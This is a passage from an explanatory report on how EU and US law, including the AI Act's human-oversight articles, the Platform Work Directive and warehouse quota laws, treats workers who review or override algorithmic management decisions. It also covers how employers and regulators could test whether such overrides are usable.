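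The structure of Article 14(4) also favours a narrow reading, because it concerns how the provider supplies the system to the deployer. If a vendor delivers software with clear explanations and a working override, and a customer later sets a target of 80 cases a day, the target is not part of what the vendor supplied. Corrêa and colleagues note that providers may not know how customers will use their systems and that the Act does not require the two to cooperate before first use.

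They also criticise the Act for not safeguarding the time available for oversight and not explicitly mentioning organisational measures. They think it could have required that overseers have sufficient time without fixing a number of minutes. They assume that the existing text does not clearly impose such a duty, although Corrêa and colleagues think guidelines and standards could still supply one.

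Employers could also argue from the qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" that six minutes a case is enough when most cases are simple. They might add that thorough testing reduces the need for human review, an idea that, according to Griesel and Matschak, the Commission's expert group on AI accepted in its ethics guidelines. "Support" may also mean less than it seems to. In a judgment on passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice required "clear and precise rules" to guide and support the officials who review automated matches. If the court used the word in the same sense here, a good manual might meet the requirement.

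The Act probably applies most clearly to a severe shortage of time. A reviewer with 30 seconds for a complicated case cannot interpret the output correctly, so the employer would have trouble meeting Article 14(4) or 26(2), even if the "support" required by Article 26(2) meant only a manual. A rule that punished every reversal would be hard to reconcile with the "authority" that Article 26(2) also requires.

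An ordinary productivity target falls between these cases. The employer applies it to all decisions, and it discourages reversals only because they take longer. A regulator could still object, but it would have to show, with evidence from that workplace, that the target made oversight ineffective. Under the current text, a company could plausibly defend a target that deters some justified reversals but still allows others.

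### What researchers mean by effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Article 14's requirements to understand the system and interpret its output correspond to epistemic access, and the powers to override and stop the system correspond to causal power. Awareness of automation bias, which the article also lists, may help with self-control. Nothing in the article's list clearly corresponds to fitting intentions, which means that the overseer wants to do her job properly.

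Some penalties may affect self-control as well as intentions. In their summary of the four conditions, Ditz and colleagues explain that a threat can undermine an overseer's self-control, because someone else is then steering her actions, while poor working conditions can weaken her motivation, which belongs under intentions. They do not discuss productivity targets, but the distinction may matter in law. Reviewers whose employer threatens to dismiss them for disagreeing with the software can naturally be described as unable to decide freely. It is harder to describe reviewers who are offered a bonus for fast work that way, even if losing the bonus would cost them as much as a fine.

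Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) distinguishes oversight failures caused by a lack of skill from those caused by harmful incentives. Laux finds that the AI Act is concerned with overseers' competence. Institutions should therefore expect overseers to fail sometimes and plan for it, for example by auditing overseers' approvals.

Ben Green is more pessimistic in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Corrêa and colleagues cite for the concern that people may fail to detect a system's errors even when they have training, authority and time. Explanations can make this worse by increasing people's trust in a malfunctioning system. If Green is right about a particular task, removing penalties will not make oversight of it effective, and the employer may have to stop using the software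 or limit what it decides.

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube, Laux and colleagues, lists motivation among the human factors in oversight, along with knowledge, skills and behaviour. It lists available time, resources and clear responsibilities as organisational factors. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so they would rate it lower if a well-trained reviewer let known errors stand.

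However, motivation depends partly on the organisation. The NaviHealth case managers who feared discipline cared about their patients, and anyone who replaced them would have faced the same pressure from the target. An employer that treats motivation as a personal quality might look for more conscientious reviewers when it should change the target.

Gaube and colleagues also recommend several layers of oversight. One person might correct individual decisions as they occur, while another looks for patterns over days or weeks and can change the software, the task or how the organisation works. The second person could notice that reversals become rare once reviewers reach ten a day, but would need enough authority over the managers who set the target to act on this.

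### How a regulator could check

Compliance with Article 14 could be reduced to a checklist. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast checklists with tests of how well people oversee a system in practice. A checklist might ask whether the overseer has had adequate training, whether she knows about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. It is cheap, but the reviewer with 80 cases would satisfy all three items, and an employer could pass without showing that its overseers prevent any harm.

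A checklist could include working conditions. Langer and colleagues mention a maximum duration for oversight tasks as one possible item, and a regulator could add a minimum time per case or a ban on counting reversals against reviewers. But the list could grow without end, and an employer might satisfy every item and still discourage disagreement in some other way.

In an empirical test, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected and corrected wrong outputs. To show the effect of incentives, the test would have to include the employer's usual targets. Suppose researchers put 16 wrong decisions among a day's 80 cases. If a reviewer corrected all 16 without a target but only 10 with one, the target would account for the other 6. A reviewer who lacked the skill to recognise errors would miss them with or without the target.

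A vendor that tested its software in a laboratory before selling it would see only the first result, so the deployer would have to run the second test. Reviewers might also behave differently if they knew researchers were watching. Langer and colleagues warn that empirical testing takes considerable expertise and money, may not produce results that apply to other workplaces, and may need repeating after the software or staff change. They suggest using it when a checklist gives an unclear result.

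Records could help identify those cases. Deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, where they control them. If the logs include the time spent on each case and the reviewer's decision, a regulator could look for reviewers who approve cases much faster near the end of a shift, or who stop reversing decisions once they are close to missing a target. Such patterns would justify a closer look but would not prove that the approved decisions were wrong.

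### The position in December 2026

Employers do not yet have to comply with Article 14. The rules for Annex III systems, which include those used at work, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for these systems.

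One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard on human oversight that could specify how much time a reviewer needs or how an employer may measure her work.

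The Commission's draft guidelines do not fill the gap because they cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission consulted on them until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The Commission has also promised separate guidance on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. That guidance could state that "support" includes sufficient time, or that employers should not penalise justified reversals. The guidance would probably influence regulators, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

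Some systems may stay outside the rules even after December 2027. The amended Article 111(2), as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, generally exempts high-risk systems that are already in service when the rules begin to apply. They lose the exemption only if their design changes significantly after that date. Platforms update their software often, so many systems may soon lose the exemption, depending on how regulators interpret a significant change. An employer that only raised its reviewers' daily target would presumably keep the exemption, because the target is not part of the system's design.

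## Laws and workplace rules that lower the cost of intervening

The AI Act requires that overseers be able to override a system but does not clearly protect them if their employer objects. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, does protect people who check a platform's automated decisions from punishment for doing so. It applies only to platform work, such as ride-hailing and food delivery, and most EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing it into national law.

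### Rights under the Platform Work Directive

Under Article 10(2), a platform must have "sufficient human resources" to oversee individual automated decisions and evaluate their effects. These reviewers must have the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override a decision. They are also protected from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for exercising their functions. In the decision rule, more staff should reduce t, the effort an override takes, because each reviewer has fewer cases. The protection reduces p·L, the expected penalty.

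The example of the reviewer with 80 cases shows what "sufficient" could mean. She would need 96 minutes beyond her eight-hour shift to handle all 80 and correct the 16 wrong decisions, so a platform with ten such reviewers would need twelve. A regulator could do the same calculation for a real platform, but only if it knew roughly how many decisions were wrong.

Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any decision of "equivalent detriment". Software can still recommend a suspension, but the account stays open if the reviewer does nothing, whereas at Amazon the automated warning went ahead if the supervisor did nothing. The drawback of requiring a human decision is delay, because a platform that suspects a driver of assault has to find someone to suspend him, even at night.

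Someone who approves a suspension every 30 seconds still meets Article 10(5)'s requirement that a human being take the decision, so the article achieves little unless regulators also enforce the staffing rule.

Article 11 covers the review of decisions already made. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person. If the platform suspends her or refuses to pay her, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. She can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated reply. Uber already promises a reply within 14 days in Colorado, so the deadline itself would improve little on that policy.

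If a decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", or compensate her if it can't. It is unclear when the two weeks start. Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March. If the two weeks run from the suspension, she should have her account back by 15 March, even though the platform has until 24 March to answer her request. A court might instead count from the result of the review. Article 18 separately gives workers a right to compensation when a platform infringes their rights under the Directive, which could cover income the courier lost while waiting.

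Article 12 requires platforms to assess whether their systems create risks of accidents, stress or physical strain, and bans them from using those systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers. This could restrict delivery deadlines that couriers can meet only by riding dangerously. But the article protects only people who have an employment relationship with the platform or whom the law treats as having one, so a self-employed courier with the same deadline can't rely on it.

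The transparency rules in Article 9 may also help drivers who overestimate the penalties. Platforms must tell workers which data and main parameters their systems use, how important each parameter is, and how a worker's behaviour affects decisions. A driver could ask whether leaving the suggested route counts against her and, if it doesn't, lower her estimate of p.

### How the Directive compares with the AI Act

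| Question | Platform Work Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Any automated system that monitors workers or takes or supports significant decisions about them | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk |
| Which workers? | People who work through platforms, including the self-employed under most of these rules | Workers in any sector, including self-employed platform workers |
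| How many overseers? | "Sufficient human resources" | No staffing rule, only a duty to give overseers the "necessary support" |
| Do overseers have authority? | Yes, including authority to override decisions | Yes, along with the ability to override outputs |
| Does the law protect overseers from reprisals? | Yes, from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment | Not expressly |
| How much time do they have for each case? | No minimum, though platforms must answer requests for review within two weeks | No minimum |
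| Must a person decide on a suspension? | Yes | Not in general |

For platforms, the Directive is broader and stricter than the AI Act. Its definitions do not mention artificial intelligence, so they cover a simple rule that closes every account rated below 4.5. Such a rule would probably fall outside the AI Act.

The Directive doesn't cover most warehouses. A picker whom Amazon employs directly does not work through a platform, so the Directive doesn't help her or the manager who might cancel her warning. The AI Act may not apply either if the software that issues the warning only adds up gaps in her scanning. The GDPR still limits fully automated decisions, but *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) points out that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets.

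### What the Directive leaves open

The Directive does not mention reviewers' quotas. Suppose the reviewer corrects all 16 wrong decisions, finishes only 56 cases, and receives a written warning for missing her target of 80. She could argue that the warning is adverse treatment for doing her job. The platform would answer that it warns everyone who misses the target, whether or not they reverse any decisions.

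The reviewer's argument looks stronger if the platform knew that reversals took five times as long as confirmations, because it could then predict that reviewers would be penalized under the target for making them. She would find it harder to win if she had only lost a bonus or received a less convenient shift. In either case, she could also argue that the platform had too few reviewers. That would help her colleagues more, because the remedy would be more staff and not just the withdrawal of one warning.

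Some reviewers may have no protection from reprisals. Article 10(2) protects the people a platform puts in charge of "oversight and evaluation". Article 11 requires contact persons to have competence, training and authority, but it does not repeat this protection. Article 10(5) does not repeat it either for the human being who decides on a suspension. A platform could appoint a small, protected oversight team and leave the daily suspensions and appeals to call-centre staff with strict targets. A court might decide that those staff also perform oversight, but governments could settle the matter by naming them in national law.

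Drivers and couriers who deviate from the app's instructions get less help. Articles 22 and 23 protect them if they complain or use their rights under the Directive, but those rights do not include leaving the app's route. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that platform drivers in research across a dozen countries said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. The Directive would give such a driver a human decision and a review if she lost her account, but it would not stop the platform from counting the refusal against her.

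The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work (89/391/EEC) goes further for employees in serious danger. An employer may not disadvantage a worker for leaving a dangerous area when the danger is serious, imminent and unavoidable. An employed courier who turns back at a flooded road could probably rely on this. The driver in the earlier example could not, because she saw only a small risk of damage to her car.

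Platforms could also switch to milder penalties. Sending a courier fewer offers does not suspend her account, so software could do it without a human decision unless a court found the harm equivalent to a suspension. A court might find this if the cut left her with almost no work, but probably not if she lost a tier that pays 5% more.

### Which countries have adopted it

A directive binds governments, so a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company until her country has passed its own law. Haász (2026), citing the news site EUobserver, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had passed one by the deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three the day before, without Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the Directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

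Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had said France would be late. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments on the day of the deadline to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively".

The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late in putting a directive into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli note that it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive on whistle-blowers. But these fines go to the EU budget, so they do not help a courier who loses her account before the law is in place.

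Platforms will face larger penalties once national laws are in force. Fines for breaching Articles 7 to 11 can reach the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This includes breaches of the rules on staffing and reprisals, where they concern data protection. Countries set their own penalties for breaches of Article 12, so the ban on undue pressure may have more force in some countries than in others. The Directive has no enforcement record yet, and the Commission does not have to review how it works until December 2029.

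### A proposal for all workplaces

The EU may extend similar rules to ordinary employers. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the Directive's safeguards apply only to platform work. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies already used AI or algorithmic management.

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law that would cover every worker and employer. Its resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), recommends that humans always make decisions about dismissal, pay and disciplinary action. The Directive does not explicitly reserve disciplinary decisions for humans, and the change would matter in warehouses, where an automated warning can be the first step towards dismissal. Workers could also ask their employer to review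 a whole system if they had good reason to think it was faulty or dangerous.

However, the Parliament's request would protect overseers less than the Directive does. It repeats the requirements for competence, training and authority to override, but omits the duty to provide enough staff and the specific protection from dismissal and discipline. It would protect "workers exercising their rights" from retaliation. A manager is also a worker, but when she cancels a warning she is carrying out a duty and may not be exercising a right. The Parliament also wants the law to be at least as protective as the Directive, so the Commission could reasonably add both missing rules.

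The European Commission plans to include algorithmic management in its Quality Jobs Act. It consulted unions and employers until 28 September and promised a proposal before the end of the year (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). Roxana Mînzatu, its executive vice-president for social rights and skills, hoped to have the proposal ready in early December, according to Aloisi and De Stefano. As of August, the Commission had not decided whether to propose one directive or several (Angene, *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). After the proposal, the Parliament and national governments would still have to agree on the text, so workers are unlikely to gain new rights soon.

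The European Trade Union Confederation's *Quality Jobs Act* (2025), a set of demands, goes beyond human review and calls for workers to have the right to "challenge and overturn" AI decisions. Employers will probably object to the cost of compliance. In its resolution, the Parliament notes that 64% of small and medium-sized firms regard regulation or paperwork as their biggest problem, and asks for obligations that suit a firm's size. A shop with one manager can't set up a separate review team, but it could easily promise not to discipline that manager for cancelling a warning.

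### Warehouse quota laws in the United States

Several US states regulate work quotas directly. California was first, with AB 701 in 2021. The law applies to employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Law Aimed at Work "Quotas" Set by Employers* (2021). These employers must give workers a written description of each quota and of any discipline for missing it.

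California's Assembly Bill 701 lets warehouse employers use quotas, but not ones that prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*, employers cannot use an unlawful quota to justify a bad performance review, a cut in hours or a dismissal. This protects a worker who misses such a quota, but she may not know at the time that it is unlawful. If she thinks it is valid, she will probably still skip safety steps, such as using a ladder, to meet it.

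It can also be hard to prove that a quota prevents safe work. An employer could plausibly say that a target of 350 items an hour allowed for one two-minute trip to fetch a ladder, because the worker could make up the time by going slightly faster. The employer would struggle to make that argument if the worker needed five trips.

The bill offers a more direct solution, according to a summary by the law firm Littler. Any action a worker took to comply with safety law would count as "time on task" and "productive time" toward a quota. If five trips took ten minutes of an hour, her target for the remaining 50 minutes would be about 292 items. She would still need a quick way to record why she had stopped scanning, so that the employer's software could count the time correctly.

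In May 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses east of Los Angeles written notice of their quotas. The commissioner counted 59,017 violations at $100 each, according to 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations*. The violations affected nearly 3,000 workers over about six months, so the fine came to roughly $2,000 a worker. The citations did not establish that Amazon's pace prevented anyone from working safely, although Fortune (2024) reported that state officials also accused the company of endangering workers.

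Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas and judged each worker over a long period against the whole site's performance. Insurance Journal's *California Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon $6M for Violating Warehouse Quotas Law* (2024) reports that the commissioner rejected this argument and treated the comparison with colleagues as the kind of system the law was meant to address. Amazon appealed. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that the commissioner had contacted more than 1,000 employers and offered those breaking the law time to correct their practices, but she said Amazon "declined to engage".

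The commissioner had good reason to reject the argument, because comparing workers with their colleagues can deter safe work more than a fixed target does. A worker with a fixed target can tell whether she has two minutes to spare. If the slowest workers get warnings, she cannot tell, because that depends on how fast everyone else works. If her colleagues skip the ladder, she will fall behind if she uses it, even though nobody would fall behind if they all used it.

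KQED reports that New York, Oregon and Washington are among the states that have since adopted similar laws. New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act, in force since 2023, also requires employers to put quotas in writing and bans quotas that prevent breaks or toilet use. None of these laws sets a maximum speed, and all of them let employers pay bonuses for faster work, which can also discourage pauses.

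### Seattle's deactivation ordinance

Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance took effect in January 2025. It covers couriers and many other gig workers, but not ride-hailing drivers, who come under state law. A platform must usually give 14 days' notice before it deactivates a worker's account, and a person must review the decision. The notice period does not apply to egregious misconduct.

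The notice lets the worker explain herself while she is still earning. She can describe the closed road or the locked gate, and a reviewer who believes her can cancel the deactivation before she loses any income. Under Uber's Colorado policy, by contrast, the courier may go without income while she waits for an answer. The drawback for customers is that a courier who steals meals may keep working for two more weeks if the platform does not treat the thefts as egregious.

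The ordinance also treats some grounds for deactivation as unreasonable, including refusing offers and having a low average customer rating. This removes the largest loss a Seattle courier could face for refusing an offer, though a platform could still give better offers to couriers who accept more of them. Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart sued the city, arguing among other things that the ordinance violated their right to free speech by regulating the content of their deactivation policies. A federal judge refused to suspend the ordinance while the case continued.

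### What employers can change themselves

Even without a new law, employers can adopt measures that reduce the effort an override takes or the chance that it leads to a penalty. Each of these measures creates some opportunity for abuse.

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave time spent on reversals out of a reviewer's target | Lowers p, the chance of a penalty for a missed target | More reviewers | A reviewer could spend too long on easy reversals, and an employer could raise the target for the other cases |
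| Excuse deviations for safety or causes outside the worker's control | Lowers p | Checking the reasons | Workers could invent hazards, and managers could demand proof that nobody has |
| Allow each worker a few unpenalised flags a month | Cuts p to zero until the allowance runs out | Some needless deviations | Workers could save their flags for badly paid jobs, and managers could hold heavy use against them |
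| Require reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing | Lowers t, the extra effort of disagreeing | Slower confirmations | Reviewers could paste in stock phrases |
| Cancel a penalty unless a manager confirms it | Moves t to the manager who wants the penalty | Some deserved penalties lapse | Managers could confirm whole batches without reading them |

An employer might protect review time by giving the reviewer credit for five cases whenever she reverses one, since a reversal takes 20 minutes and a confirmation takes 4. But if she learned to reverse decisions carelessly in 8 minutes, she would earn credit two and a half times as fast by reversing as by confirming. Leaving reversals out of the target avoids this problem, because she would gain only a slower day from an unnecessary reversal.

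A rule that excuses deviations can fail if reporting them takes too long. The driver in the earlier example would gain $16 by avoiding the hazardous street but expected to lose $20 through a possible strike. If a safety exemption halved the chance of a strike, her expected loss would fall to $10 and she would leave the route. But if she had to spend 20 minutes on a report and valued her time at $24 an hour, the report would cost her another $8. Her total loss of $18 would exceed the $16 gain, so she would stay on the street. If she could report the hazard with one tap after parking, she would still leave the route.

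Employers can collect some of the evidence automatically. The software could record waits at restaurants, as one of the Chinese couriers suggested, and excuse every delay on a street the city has closed. In a 2020 case in Bologna, described by Simet and Bacciarelli, a court found that Deliveroo had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been sick or on strike. A company that ignores the reasons for missed work may already be breaking the law.

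A monthly allowance of unquestioned overrides suits cases where evidence is hard to find. A courier could flag an instruction as unsafe or unworkable and depart from it without being questioned, until she had used up her flags. With four flags a month, a courier who meets ten real hazards would still risk a penalty for avoiding six of them, so the employer should allow more flags on difficult routes. If twenty couriers flagged the same street in a month, the company could also use those flags to correct the map, and nobody would need to override that route again.

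Requiring written reasons for confirmations as well as reversals takes a lot of time if the employer does it for every case. Suppose the reviewer spends 6 of the 20 minutes for a reversal writing reasons. If each confirmation also needed 6 minutes of writing, her 80 cases would take 960 minutes, or two full shifts. The employer could instead pick eight of the 64 confirmations at random and require reasons only for those, which would add 48 minutes. Not knowing in advance which ones would be picked, she would have some incentive to review them all properly.

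Employees can often see problems with these measures before managers do. A packer may know, for example, that a new safety code takes five screens to enter, or that her manager questions everyone who uses it. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consultation with workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality.

### How to test whether an override is usable

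An employer that adopts these measures should check whether people can override the system in time and without being worse off for it. It could start by mixing known errors into a reviewer's ordinary cases. Old cases are best, such as deactivations the company later admitted were mistaken, because no worker loses income if the reviewer gets one wrong.

The employer should spread the planted errors over several weeks so that reviewers do not recognise a test day. It should also plant correct decisions that look doubtful, or a reviewer could pass by reversing every decision. If a team reversed 40 of 50 planted errors, its estimated reversal rate for errors would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. With only ten planted errors, the estimate would be too uncertain to be very useful.

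The second step is to time the reversals, from when the reviewer opens the case until she finishes any follow-up, including calls to the driver and the written reasons. Multiplying that time by the likely number of wrong decisions shows whether the reversals fit into paid hours, and for the reviewer with 80 cases they do not.

The employer then has to track what happens to reviewers who override decisions. Over the next six months or year, it could compare the pay, warnings, shifts and contract renewals of reviewers who reversed many decisions with those of reviewers who reversed few. Some people reverse decisions carelessly and deserve a poor review, so a fairer comparison would include only reviewers who did equally well on the planted cases.

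Random assignment of cases would make the evidence stronger, because some reviewers would then get more wrong decisions to review than others by chance. If those reviewers later had lower scores or more warnings, the most likely explanation would be that the employer's targets penalised them for correcting mistakes.

To test the exemption for drivers and warehouse workers, a company could send trained testers to a pick-up point with a wrong map pin, or place a harmless barrier across an aisle and instruct them to pick from it. Neither test should involve a real hazard. The tester would not follow the instruction, would report why, and would monitor her account for the next month. If her standing fell or she stopped receiving offers, the exemption would not be working in practice. Unions could run a similar check with volunteers' accounts, although platforms might object if it delayed real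 orders.

An employer could easily make such a test too easy by choosing obvious errors or by relaxing the target while it ran. An outside body should therefore choose the planted cases and see the usual targets. Once national laws are in force, platforms in the EU will have to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. They could run the test as part of that evaluation and give the representatives the results, including what happened to the reviewers who disagreed most often.
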